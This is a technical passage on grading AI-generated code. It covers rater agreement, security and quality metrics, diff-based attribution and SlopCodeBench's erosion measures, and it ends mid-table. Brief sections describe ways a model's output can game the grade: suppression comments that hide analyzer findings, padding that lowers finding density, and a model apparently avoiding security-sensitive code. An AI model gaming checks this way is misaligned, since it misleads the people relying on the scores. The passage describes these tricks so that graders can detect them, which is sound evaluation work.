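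A low correlation can also come from disagreement among the human raters. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) had people and models rate short written summaries of code. For accuracy, adequacy and conciseness, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which works much like kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 between people, and from 0.24 to 0.40 between people and models. The models could hardly have done better, because the people agreed so little with each other. On another task, though, people agreed with each other at 0.44 and with the models at only 0.22, so there the models were clearly worse.

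### How rater disagreement limits a tool

*VeeReview* (2026) presents a tool for checking whether coding agents verify what they build, and compares the tool's labels with human ones. The human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.154, far below the minimum of 0.61 that the study had set. The tool disagreed with them too, but this doesn't show whether the tool is bad, because even a perfect tool would have disagreed with most of them.

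More concrete questions can produce much better agreement. In *MKA* (2026), which grades AI agents on professional tasks outside programming, people decided whether an answer met specific criteria, and their agreement was 0.996. The automated grader reached 0.911. Because the human figure is so close to 1, the gap is due to the grader's errors.

If two raters' ratings correlate at r, even a perfect measure of the opinion they share would correlate with either rater's ratings at only √r. This assumes that each rating combines the shared opinion with personal noise, and that the raters are equally noisy. Kadam's ratings correlate with the second rater's at 0.66, so the limit on the correlation is √0.66, or about 0.81.

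The correlation between Kadam's ratings and the finding count is exactly that size. Taken at face value, this would make SonarQube's count a perfect measure of everything the two raters agree on, which is very hard to believe given how many false positives the tool produced in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*.

More likely, the assumption that the raters are equally noisy is wrong. Kadam may have rated more consistently than the second rater, or his idea of maintainable code may be closer to the analyzer's rules than other people's ideas are. The Claude judge's results fit either explanation. Averaging the scores of two equally good raters should cancel some noise and raise the correlation with the judge, but here it fell from 0.79 to 0.72. These figures imply, by a rough calculation, that the judge's correlation with the second rater alone is only about 0.5. The correlation between findings and the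 second rater's scores would be more reliable than the −0.81 figure, and it is probably much weaker.

The choice of programs affects correlations just as strongly. Ranking a clean ten-line function above a tangled thousand-line one is much easier than ranking two decent solutions to the same task. Suppose a tool's scores correlate with ratings at 0.81 in a very mixed sample. If the same tool is used on a sample half as varied, and the ratings scatter around the score as much as before, the correlation drops to 0.57. In a sample a quarter as varied, it drops to 0.33, close to what the static model achieved on CoReEval.

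So a correlation from a broad sample is weak evidence that the score can tell similar programs apart. A team choosing between ten solutions to one task needs to know how well the score ranks solutions within a single task, and none of the correlations above measures that.

### What developers complain about

Even a perfect correlation between the scores and the ratings would only cover what the raters could see. Kadam cites a 2026 study by Szych and Schwerk as evidence that developers notice problems with production readiness that no benchmark metric captures. The best source for a list of such problems is *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), which sorts complaints about AI-generated code into 87 types.

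The complaints came from three sources. A search for commit messages like "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" produced 230 usable fixes from 2022 to 2025. Shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model apologized produced 453 exchanges about real mistakes. Interviews with 20 developers and researchers added 185 passages.

Tufano and colleagues did not match their types to analyzers, so the last two columns of this table are based on judgment, and some entries are debatable. "Within reach" means an ordinary parser, type checker or analyzer has rules for at least some forms of the problem.

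| Category | Share of complaints | Within reach | Mostly out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 39% | Variables without a value, files used after closing, poor error handling | Wrong algorithm, missing features, calls to the wrong function |
| Build and compilation | 25% | Syntax errors, type errors, missing imports, functions that don't exist | Wrong file paths |
| Maintainability and readability | 12% | Copied code, unexplained numbers, formatting | Ignoring the project's architecture or its existing functions |
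| Configuration | 6% | Some missing dependencies | Wrong server or repository settings |
| Performance | 4% | Resources never released | Unnecessary work |
| Testing | 4% | Very little | Wrong expected results, superficial tests |
| User interface | 4% | Very little | Wrong text, broken layout |
| Documentation | 4% | Missing documentation | Misleading or outdated explanations |

By a generous count, static analysis could detect about 30 of the 87 types. Thirteen of those are build and compilation errors, most of which would also make a program fail its tests. But calls to nonexistent functions were almost as common as wrong algorithms, with about 70 complaints each, and a type checker can find such a call even in a branch that has never been run.

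The right-hand column is unlikely to shrink much, because some mistakes contain nothing an analyzer would flag. For example, Copilot updated a download script to a new version of OpenSSL but made up the checksum, so the script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. In another project, it sorted a poll's options alphabetically, "for no reason" according to the developer.

Analyzers can detect only some duplication, even though it is a textbook code smell and half the interviewees complained about it. An analyzer can easily find a class defined twice in one file, but in one conversation the model had rewritten a component that the project already had. A tool that compares text will miss that kind of duplication if the new version uses different code.

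Another model removed a long parameter list during a refactoring but created an overly long method. An analyzer could report both smells, but a grader who checked only whether the first was gone would count the change as a success.

The shares in the table would make poor weights for a grade. People write commit messages about bugs and argue with ChatGPT about code that doesn't run, but a confusing structure may slow developers down for years without anyone recording it. Maintainability accounts for only 12% of the complaints, but it came up in 19 of the 20 interviews.

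The complaints were hard to classify. When two researchers labeled the same commit independently, they chose exactly the same types in 40% of cases and the same broad category in 65%. They then settled their differences with two more colleagues. An analyzer tested against these labels can be expected to disagree with them about as often, even if it works well.

### A validation procedure

A team that wants to use a score can check it in a week or two. For example, a team that now has a model write much of its code might want to know whether the scores from its Pylint configuration reflect how maintainable that code is at all.

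The sample should come from the team's own tasks and contain the kind of code that the score will grade. A stratified sample divides the programs into groups, for example by model, type of task and length, and draws some from each. It should include programs without any findings, so that the team can see what the analyzer misses. It should leave out failing programs if they will get no credit for quality anyway. The team should draw the sample before looking at the scores, as Kadam did. If it picks extra programs with very high or very low counts, it has to reweight the results to normal proportions, or the correlation will be too high.

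An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100 programs, and 0.42 to 0.57 with 400. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to discard useless signals, but not to rank two similar ones. Even with 440 outputs, Kadam could not separate the techniques he compared, because their average ratings differed from those of his reference method by at most 0.19 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

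At least two people should rate each program, preferably people who maintain similar code. The person who configured the analyzer should not be a rater. Raters should see the programs in random order, without the model's name or the analyzer's report. Deleting comments such as `# pylint: disable` also helps, because they reveal that somebody has run a linter.

The rubric should describe each score in terms of work. For the shop, the two ends and the middle could be:

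- **5**: a change to one business rule means editing one obvious place.
- **3**: the same change affects several places, but they are easy to find.
- **1**: rewriting the code would be safer than changing it.

By this rubric, Version A gets a 5 and Version B perhaps a 2. The raters should try the rubric on about 20 programs and discuss their differences before they rate the real sample. It is also worth timing other developers as they make a real change to each program in a small subset, to see whether low ratings go with slow or faulty changes.

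Comparing pairs is easier than scoring if the only question is whether a revision made code better. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) invited 45 students to compare methods before and after a model's fix. Acting as a project's maintainer, the students chose the more readable version. The order was randomized, and at least two people judged each fix. Comparing pairs doesn't give a cut-off for accepting code, though, because the better version may still be bad.

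The first step is to calculate how well the raters agree with each other. *MKA* compares every pair of people on the same items, which gives a human ceiling, then compares the automated grader with each person in the same way. Comparing the grader with the majority vote, but people with each other, makes the grader look better than it is, because a majority vote has less noise than one person. If the raters barely agree, the team should fix the rubric before judging any grader.

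*MKA* estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap over tasks. It repeatedly draws a set of tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the agreement each time, and takes the range that covers 95% of the results. Drawing whole tasks matters when several programs solve the same task, because those programs are not independent evidence.

Each signal then needs its own comparison with the ratings: unused code, copied branches, security findings, Cognitive Complexity and the LLM judge. A total score can correlate well with the ratings because of one useful rule while twenty others add noise. The calculation is also worth repeating within each task if the score will rank solutions to the same task.

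Every signal also has to face program length as a rival. The partial correlation estimates how findings relate to ratings among programs of equal length:

`r(f,q | l) = (r(f,q) − r(f,l) × r(q,l)) / √((1 − r(f,l)²) × (1 − r(q,l)²))`

Suppose the number of findings correlates with human quality ratings at −0.6 and with code length at 0.8, and length correlates with ratings at −0.6. The partial correlation between findings and ratings, controlling for length, is (−0.6 + 0.48) / (0.6 × 0.8), or −0.25. Most of the apparent agreement came from length, which the team could have measured by counting lines. Controlling for length can overcorrect if a model pads its code, because the extra length is then itself a fault, so the team should look at both the raw and partial correlations.

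If the team uses the ratings to choose rules, weights or cut-offs, it should use one half of the sample for this and report the agreement on the other half. It also has to repeat the check, at least on a small sample, whenever it changes the model or starts feeding the findings back to the model, because agreement measured on ordinary code may not hold once a model is working to reduce the number of findings.

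## Combining findings and test results into one grade

Once a team knows which signals match its engineers' judgement, it has to combine them with the test results, and small choices in how it does this can change which model ranks first. The usual order is to run the tests, decide how to treat programs that fail, run the analyzers, remove duplicate findings, weight the rest, adjust for length, average over tasks and estimate the margin of error.

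### Programs that fail the tests

The grader should record more than pass or fail, because a program that doesn't parse or never finishes needs its own label. It also makes sense to run the analyzers on failed programs, even if those programs will get no credit. This takes little extra work, and Kadam recommends reporting quality both for all code and for correct code only.

A grader can remove credit from failed programs in two ways. It can score them zero and keep them in the average, which is a test gate in the strict sense and measures how often a model delivers good working code. It can also exclude them from the average, which measures how good the working code is, regardless of how rarely the model produces it.

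*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a security benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages, each with functional tests and security tests. The security tests run the program and check what happens, for example whether a hostile input makes it read memory it shouldn't. Every task has one reference solution that passes both sets of tests and at least one that works but is insecure, so the security tests have to distinguish the two.

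CWEval reports two scores. The first, func@k, is pass@k on the functional tests. The second, func-sec@k, uses the same formula but counts a program as a success only if it passes both sets:

`func-sec@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)`

Here n is the number of programs sampled for a task and b is the number that are both functional and secure. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Four work but are not secure, three are secure but do not work, two are both and one is neither. A random group of five is certain to include at least one program that works, and has a 0.996 probability of including at least one that is secure. Both figures look nearly perfect when reported separately, but func-sec@5, which requires the same program to pass both sets of tests, is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

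Peng and colleagues used the two scores to recheck SafeCoder, a training method for secure code. Its developers had measured function and security on separate benchmarks and found much better security with no loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder cut the func@1 of a small CodeLlama model from 30.8% to 15.4%, and its func-sec@1 from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose slightly, from 45% to 48%. A grader who counted only the working programs would therefore report a small improvement in security, even though the model produced half as many of them. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

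Subtracting one score from the other can also hide improvement. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models and tracked the gap between func@k and func-sec@k. For Google's largest models, the gap at k = 1 barely changed, from 0.31 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94, so func-sec@1, the share of first attempts that both worked and were secure, rose from 0.38 to about 0.66.

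The main argument against a test gate is that it treats a program with one wrong edge case like an empty file. The gate also passes every mistake in the tests on to the quality score. A milder option can be used when the model was asked to improve existing code. In its runtime tasks, *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) counts a faster version that gives wrong answers as no change, so the model is credited with the speed of the original code. This makes sense when a developer could simply reject the edit, but it doesn't work for new code, which has no original to fall back on.

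Some methods give a failed program a score of minus infinity. Kadam reports that Blyth and colleagues' revision loop does this. The score works for choosing between candidates, but a benchmark can't use it because a single failure would make the average minus infinity.

### Duplicates and severity weights

The analyzers, in their fixed configuration, should run on exactly the file that the tests ran, including any imports that the benchmark added. Keeping only one rule per fault prevents most duplicates. If the tools still overlap, the grader can map every rule to a shared category and merge findings with the same category and line. Improta and colleagues mapped Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy rules to the defect types of Orthogonal Defect Classification. They grouped Semgrep's security findings by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weaknesses. Mapping the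 rules takes more work, but it also makes findings in Python, Java and C comparable.

A program can break the same rule many times, as with OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's near-constant Pylint warnings. If one habit causes nearly all the repeats, counting each rule once per program gives a fairer idea of how many things are wrong. Counting every occurrence is better when each one needs its own repair, as with SQL queries built by joining strings.

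Then come the weights. Without them, every finding has a weight of 1, which is itself a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues' results for easy problems show what it can do:

| Passing programs, easy problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-k1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint findings per program | 9.25 | 4.74 |
| Of these, in Pylint's "error" category | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Kimi's programs have about half as many total findings as Gemini's, but five times as many errors. Gemini would score better only if an error counted for more than 21 ordinary findings. A grader who picks a weight of 10 would therefore rank the two models differently from one who picks 30, using the same data.

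The weights can come from the tool's own severity labels, from estimated repair times or from the team. Tool labels are convenient but differ between tools. A team's own weights fit its needs better, as long as the team sets them before it sees any model's results and bases them on a comparison with human ratings. The team should also report how much the weights can change before the models' ranking changes. The safest option may be to report a separate count for each severity level instead of adding serious and trivial findings together.

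### Per program or per line

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A passes 80, and its passing programs average 20 lines and 0.4 findings. Model B passes 70, and its passing programs average 40 lines and 0.6 findings.

A has fewer findings per program, but B has a lower finding density. A's passing programs contain 32 findings in 1,600 lines, or 20 per thousand lines, while B's contain 42 findings in 2,800 lines, or 15 per thousand.

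This happens with real models too. On hard contest problems, Huang and colleagues found 12.4 Pylint findings per passing program for Claude Opus 4 and 13.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's programs were much shorter, so it had 453 findings per thousand lines, compared with 318 for DeepSeek-R1.

If both models did the same tasks, findings per program is the better main figure, because a model can't improve it by writing extra lines. Density (findings per line of code) is more useful when the tasks differ. A third option is to divide each program's count by the typical count for that task, but this is impossible for easy tasks where the typical count is zero.

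The failed programs can reverse all of these conclusions. Suppose A's 20 failures are serious attempts that average 40 lines and one finding each. B's 30 failures could be four-line stubs with no findings, or tangled programs that average 60 lines and two findings each.

| | Model A | Model B, failures are stubs | Model B, failures are tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per program, passing only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
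| Finding density, passing only | 20.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Findings per program, all 100 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Finding density, all 100 | 21.7 | 14.4 | 22.2 |

Model B scores better on both measures when the stubs are included, but model A does when the tangled programs are included instead. The working code is the same in both cases, so a ranking based on all programs may mostly reflect how each model fails.

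### Averaging over tasks

Graders can average the density of findings across programs in two ways. Suppose a 10-line program and a 190-line program have one finding each. Dividing the total findings by the total lines gives 10 per thousand lines, while averaging the two programs' densities gives about 53. Huang and colleagues use the first method and point out that it gives long programs more weight. The second method weights every program equally, but a single finding in a tiny program can then dominate the average.

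If the model writes several programs per task, the grader should average the scores within each task before averaging across tasks. Otherwise, once failing programs are dropped, an easy task with ten passing programs counts ten times as much as a hard task with one. A task with no passing programs has no quality score. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave such cells blank, which is more honest than entering a zero or a perfect score.

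The mix of tasks also matters. One of the code weaknesses the study covers is failure to check a cryptographic signature properly. Of the working programs for tasks involving this weakness, 73% were insecure in Go and only 4% in Python, because the Python library requires the programmer to specify the algorithm before it will decode a token. A Python team would learn very little about its own risk here from an average over five languages.

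### The margin of error

A paired bootstrap estimates how much of the difference between two models could come from the choice of tasks. It draws tasks as the bootstrap for rater agreement does, but keeps both models' results for each task together and recalculates the difference in every draw.

Testing both models on the same tasks narrows the confidence interval for the difference between them, because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both models solve 65, A alone solves 15, B alone solves 5 and neither solves 15. The paired interval for A's 10-point lead is roughly 2 to 18 points. If the grader used a separate set of tasks for each model, the interval would be about −2 to 22 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

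The same draws can be used for the quality measures. For density, the grader has to total the findings and lines again in each draw, because averaging the old ratios would give a different quantity.

Sampling more programs per task doesn't make up for having few tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues analyzed 11,900 programs per model, but from only 119 tasks. They tested for significance with a regression that groups results by task, which does a similar job to the bootstrap, and could not distinguish Google's small change in the gap from chance. The 119 tasks are not all independent, because Peng and colleagues made many of them by translating others into a second language. Drawing a task and its translations as one unit would probably widen the margins somewhat.

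### Sum, product, ranking or profile

The grader has a pass rate and one or more quality measures for each model. To compare ways of combining them, we can define a program's quality as 1 minus half its number of findings, assuming no program has more than two. A's passing programs then average 0.8 and B's average 0.7, while A's failing programs average 0.5 and B's stubs get a perfect 1.0.

With equal weights and no gate, a weighted sum of pass rate and average quality gives A 0.770 and B 0.745. B is close only because its 30 stubs raise its average quality to 0.79, above A's 0.74. B would win if quality had more than two thirds of the weight. With a gate that sets the quality of failures to zero, average quality falls to 0.64 for A and 0.49 for B, and A wins whatever the weights are.

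A weighted sum is easy to explain, but it lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on any other. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents RACE, a benchmark that scores models on correctness, readability, maintainability and efficiency. Its overall scores match a plain average of the four. Half of the maintainability score is the average Maintainability Index, apparently calculated whether or not the code passes its tests. Of the 28 models, CodeLlama-34B-Python solved the fewest problems (19.2%) and had the highest index (85.3), while o1-mini solved the most (70.1%) and had the lowest (64.4). The index didn't change which model came first, but it supplied almost half of CodeLlama's overall score of 23.6 despite the model's poor correctness.

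Multiplying the scores prevents this kind of compensation, because a zero in either one makes the result zero. The multiplication has to happen within each program, before averaging. Multiplying pass (1 or 0) by quality for each program and then averaging gives 0.64 and 0.49, the same as the gated quality. Multiplying the two ungated averages gives 0.59 and 0.55, which again gives B credit for its stubs.

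NoFunEval uses a product for a different reason. In many of its tasks, a model must remove a CodeQL warning from a file, and running tests on files from so many projects would have taken a lot of work. An empty file would remove every warning, so Singhal and colleagues multiply the CodeQL result (1 if the warning is gone, otherwise 0) by the similarity between the model's edit and a human-approved reference edit. Emptying the file then scores very low, but, as Kadam notes, so does a good edit that differs from the reference. If the reference for Version B of the shipping function only replaced the bare `except:` with a more specific one, a model that rewrote the function as Version A would lose most of its credit.

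With a gate followed by ranking, the grader discards the programs that fail the tests and sorts the rest by findings, so it never has to combine test results and quality in a formula. This is a natural choice for picking one of several candidates for the same task. However, ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a program with 40 findings may be only one place behind a program with none. To compare models in the same way, the grader can rank them by pass rate and use quality only where the paired interval for the difference in pass rate includes zero.

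The fourth option is a profile, which reports the scores side by side. Kadam chose this, as did Huang and colleagues, who wanted to avoid subjective weights between measures with different meanings. A profile also shows losses that an overall score would hide. For example, in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, OpenAI's newest models have a smaller security gap than its first ones, but they are worse at preventing out-of-bounds reads, a fault that neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini had in any working program.

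However, a profile doesn't show which model is best overall. A sensible compromise for comparing models is to put one joint measure at the top of the profile, such as the share of tasks where the program passes its tests and has no serious findings. CQBench has a strict version of the quality requirement, a "clean gate" that Claude Opus 4.8 passed on only a minority of tasks in each language. A gate this strict needs well-chosen rules so that a good program doesn't fail because of one trivial finding.

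### Quality on request

The prompts in RACE and NoFunEval specify which quality the code should have. A RACE prompt may require camel case names (`shippingCost`), functions under 20 lines or a comment on every line. A program gets credit for meeting such a requirement only if it is also correct. NoFunEval's basic prompt for maintainability includes the title of the CodeQL warning that the model should remove.

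Kadam argues that such benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions about quality rather than the quality of the code it writes by default. The two can conflict. Python's usual style is snake case (`shipping_cost`), and Pylint's default rules report camel case as a fault, so a model that follows RACE's request for camel case would get more Pylint findings than one that ignores it.

Scores also depend on how much guidance the prompt includes. On NoFunEval's maintainability tasks, GPT-4 scored 33.2 with the basic prompt and 51.1 when the prompt included a developer's hints about which programming concepts to use.

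Compliance is still worth measuring because teams have their own rules and because it is harder to fake by memorizing answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on the test problems until it solved 89% to 98% of them, compared with 7% to 33% for a model trained on other data. The share of programs that were correct and also met the stated requirement rose much less, from 19% to 44%. Almost all of the 2024 models in the study scored near zero when each task had five requirements, though newer models may well do better.

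A prompt that measures default quality should describe only the task. CWEval therefore avoids any hint about security, even words like "safe" in variable names. Running the same tasks again with a request for quality shows how the request changes the results. When Peng and colleagues told the models to write secure code, Claude 3.5 Haiku's func-sec@10 rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, but Llama 3.1 70B's func-sec@1 fell from 39.6% to 36.9% because it wrote fewer working programs. A report should state which prompt was used for each grade, and all models in a comparison need the same one.

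### Faults in the grade itself

Some differences between models come from the grading. Most of these can be seen in the data if the grader has kept the counts for each rule and program.

**Suppression comments** tell an analyzer to ignore a line. Adding `# pylint: disable=bare-except` to Version B removes a finding without fixing anything. In the data, one model's count for a rule drops to almost nothing even though its code still has the pattern. The comments are easy to find, and Ruff and Bandit have options that ignore them. A simple check is to analyze all the code twice, once with the comments in effect and once ignoring them, and compare the counts. Models may be copying these comments from human code rather than gaming the grade, but the suppressed findings should count either way.

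Padding shows up as a falling density of findings while findings per program stay level or rise. Counting comments and blank lines as lines can change which model has the higher density. In Huang and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's passing programs on easy problems averaged 34.5 lines, of which 12.6 were source code, while EXAONE-4.0-32B's averaged 15.3 lines, of which 13.4 were source code. Gemini had fewer findings than EXAONE per thousand lines of any kind (268 against 437) but more per thousand lines of source code (732 against 499). Gemini's comments may be useful, but they shouldn't lower its density of findings. Counting only source lines solves this, and running the same formatter on all programs stops a model from gaining by spreading one formula over five lines. Neither removes useless statements, which is another reason to report findings per program as well.

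**Missing imports** can produce false findings. If a benchmark supplies the imports and the grader saves only the model's function, the analyzer will report undefined names in code that runs correctly. The sign is one rule firing at a similar rate for every model, often in programs that passed. Kimi's 0.27 errors per passing program are worth checking for this, because an undefined name would normally have crashed the tests. Missing code can also hide real findings. Peng and colleagues reran the analyzer of CyberSecEval, an older security benchmark, on its 1,916 vulnerable samples. It flagged only 562, since many samples were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

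An easy way to check whether style rules are drowning out bug warnings is to remove all the bug rules and recalculate the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the grade is effectively a style grade. A table of the ten most frequent rules usually shows which rules are responsible.

Changing the version of the static analysis tool makes every model's count of findings jump at once, often with rule names that did not appear before. The jump is harder to notice when the grader reuses old models' scores from an earlier run and analyzes only the new models with the new version. The grader can catch this by re-analyzing a fixed set of programs before every comparison. If any count differs, the grader needs to analyze all the models' code again.

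Changes to the tests can cause the same problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues made three minor fixes to CWEval's tests but reused the original results for four older models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Those four are the starting points for their Google and OpenAI trends. Three fixes among 119 tasks can't explain why OpenAI's gap narrowed by 17.5 points, but they could matter for Google's 2.7-point change.

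## Grading changes to an existing repository

When a model writes a new function, every static analysis finding in it can be attributed to the model. But most professional programming changes existing code, where counting every finding would penalize a model for faults that were already there and could give another a good grade just for working on a clean repository. A fair grade has to be based on the difference between the code before and after the change.

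### Findings before and after

Suppose the shop starts delivering to France and asks an agent to add the new prices to Version B of the shipping function. The agent adds a branch and also edits the exception handler. In this extract, a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a removed one:

```diff
             else:
                 cost = 9.0 + 3.0 * weight_kg
+        elif country == "FR":
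+            if is_member:
+                cost = (6.0 + 2.0 * weight_kg) * 0.5
+            else:
+                cost = 6.0 + 2.0 * weight_kg
         quotes.append(cost)
         return cost
-    except:
+    except Exception:
         return 0.0
```

French parcels now have the right price, and the four old tests still pass. The grader runs Pylint on both versions with the same five rules turned on:

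| Finding | Line before | Line after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared default list | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Too many branches | | 1 | Introduced |
| `cost` possibly has no value | 18 | 23 | Moved |
| Bare `except:` | 20 | | Removed |
| Overly broad `except Exception:` | | 25 | Introduced |

The total rises from three findings to four because the agent introduced two and removed one. Its five new lines also pushed an existing finding down the file. Matching findings by line number alone would count the moved finding as both removed and introduced, giving three introduced and two removed.

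*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of commits (saved sets of changes) by AI assistants, avoids most of this problem. It matches findings that have the same rule and message and are on the same or a nearby line. It counts an unmatched finding as introduced only if the commit changed the line the finding is on. In the shop's example, that condition would exclude the finding about too many branches, because Pylint reports it on the function's first line, which the agent didn't touch. For findings about a whole function, it is better to check whether the change touched any part of the function. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of complexity feedback for agents, similarly tracks every edited function that exceeds its complexity limit.

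The two findings about the exception handler are the same fault, because a parcel to Spain still ships for free. If the grader maps the rules that produced them to one category, it counts the finding as unchanged.

Reporting introduced and removed findings separately is safer than subtracting one from the other, because with a net count an agent could offset a new SQL injection vulnerability by deleting ten unused imports. Removing old findings isn't always an improvement, since unrequested edits make a change harder to review.

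The analyzers also have to run on files that the agent didn't edit. If the agent had renamed the parameter `is_member`, any call that passes the argument by its old name would fail, and a type checker would report the error in a file that isn't in the diff.

### Finding the author

Version-control systems such as Git record who last changed each line. If an agent makes a whole commit by itself, that record is enough to attribute most findings to the agent or a person, but people and models often edit the same line.

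Google's programming tools record which bytes of code came from AI. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to divide findings between AI and human authors. If AI wrote 30 of the 40 characters on a faulty line, three quarters of the finding counts toward the AI total and one quarter toward the human total.

Even perfect records of authorship don't always show who caused a finding. Suppose a person wrote a line that gives `cost` a starting value, and an agent deleted it. The warning about the missing value would appear on a later line that the person also wrote. Comparing the code before and after the agent's commit correctly attributes this finding to the agent, as long as the grader doesn't ignore findings on unchanged lines.

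### Duplication and coupling

A well-written function can still be a bad addition to a repository that already has a similar one. To catch this, the grader can run a clone detector on the whole repository before and after the change and count the added lines that belong to a clone. It should count copies of existing code separately, because the usual fix is to call the existing code instead.

A clone detector will flag the French branch as a copy of the other three if it ignores the numbers, but not if it compares them. Neither setting would catch the duplication if the shop's website already displayed French prices from a table in another file, because the table looks nothing like the branch. A reviewer or an LLM judge with access to the rest of the repository is more likely to notice it.

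How much copying is acceptable depends on the project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scored 473 Python repositories for duplicated and otherwise redundant code. Flask, a small web framework, scored 0.11, while Hugging Face's Transformers library scored 0.45 because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. A new file that closely resembles its neighbors follows convention in Transformers, but the same amount of copying in Flask would be a reason to reject the change.

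A simple way to measure added coupling is to count the new dependencies between the project's own modules and separately flag any that are circular. For example, if an agent makes a shipping function look up memberships in the customer database, the function gains a dependency, and nobody can test a shipping price without a database. A new dependency is less of a concern if neighboring modules already have it than if it connects parts of the project that are otherwise kept separate.

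### Agents that extend their own code

One change to Version B does little harm, but adding a tenth country in the same style would do much more. SlopCodeBench tests what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier code. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote for earlier checkpoints, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

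In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text and regular expressions. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version will find the later additions harder. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses its internal structure.

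Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity and its number of source lines:

`mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)`

`erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions`

With France added, Version B has a complexity of 10 and 26 lines, so its mass is 10 × √26, or about 51. Suppose the rest of the shop's code consists of simple functions with a total mass of 100. Erosion is still zero because no function has a complexity above 10. Adding Spain in the same way raises the complexity to 12 and the mass to about 67, so erosion jumps to 67/167, or 0.40. A small project's erosion score can therefore go from perfect to bad with one added branch, although the jumps are smaller in a large project.

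The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are redundant:

`verbosity = lines that are flagged, cloned or both / all lines`

The flags come from 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as variables that the code uses only once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 50 cloned lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

Orlanski and colleagues considered the Maintainability Index, which combines size and complexity in one score, but thought it too broad for tracking particular kinds of decline. A combined score could hide an increase in repetition when no function becomes complex, or an increase in one function's complexity when the program hardly grows. If an agent wrote a separate copy of a function for each country, for example, its code would have low erosion and high verbosity.

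None of the 15 models in the study solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, the code must pass all the tests for that checkpoint and the earlier ones. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

The worst growth often came when the agent repeated a pattern instead of replacing it. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

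The leading models' small quality penalties on FrontierCode don't contradict this decline, which may take many changes to build up.

### Comparison with human repositories

To check whether this decline is normal, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for up to 30 randomly chosen commits from each of the 473 Python repositories.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
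| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in average levels is large and doesn't depend on the repositories' popularity. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had almost the same averages as those with more than 10,000.

The growth rates are harder to compare. Each step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while each step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain a typo correction or a year of work. The agents also wrote small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were mature. A fairer test would give people the same 36 problems.

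The verbosity rules also put the agents at a disadvantage, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of them after seeing wasteful code from agents. There may be no rules for wasteful habits typical of people. This bias can't explain the growth in verbosity, though, because the density of rule violations rose by only 0.3% during the runs, while duplication nearly doubled.

SlopCodeBench is well suited to testing whether erosion makes code harder to change, because every program has to be changed again. Erosion had a correlation of only −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint. The number of lines had a stronger correlation with that pass rate (−0.21) and was also a better predictor of the next checkpoint's cost (0.50, against 0.17 for erosion). Later checkpoints have both longer programs and more old requirements to satisfy, so even the result for length may not mean that long code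 causes failures. Still, these results give graders little reason to prefer erosion to a line count for predicting whether the next change will work. Erosion may still matter to human developers, whom the benchmark does not test.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three models one of two extra instructions. The "anti-slop" prompt warns against faults such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt includes much of the same advice and an instruction to plan before writing. The table shows the results for the plain, anti-slop and plan-first prompts, in that order.

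| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
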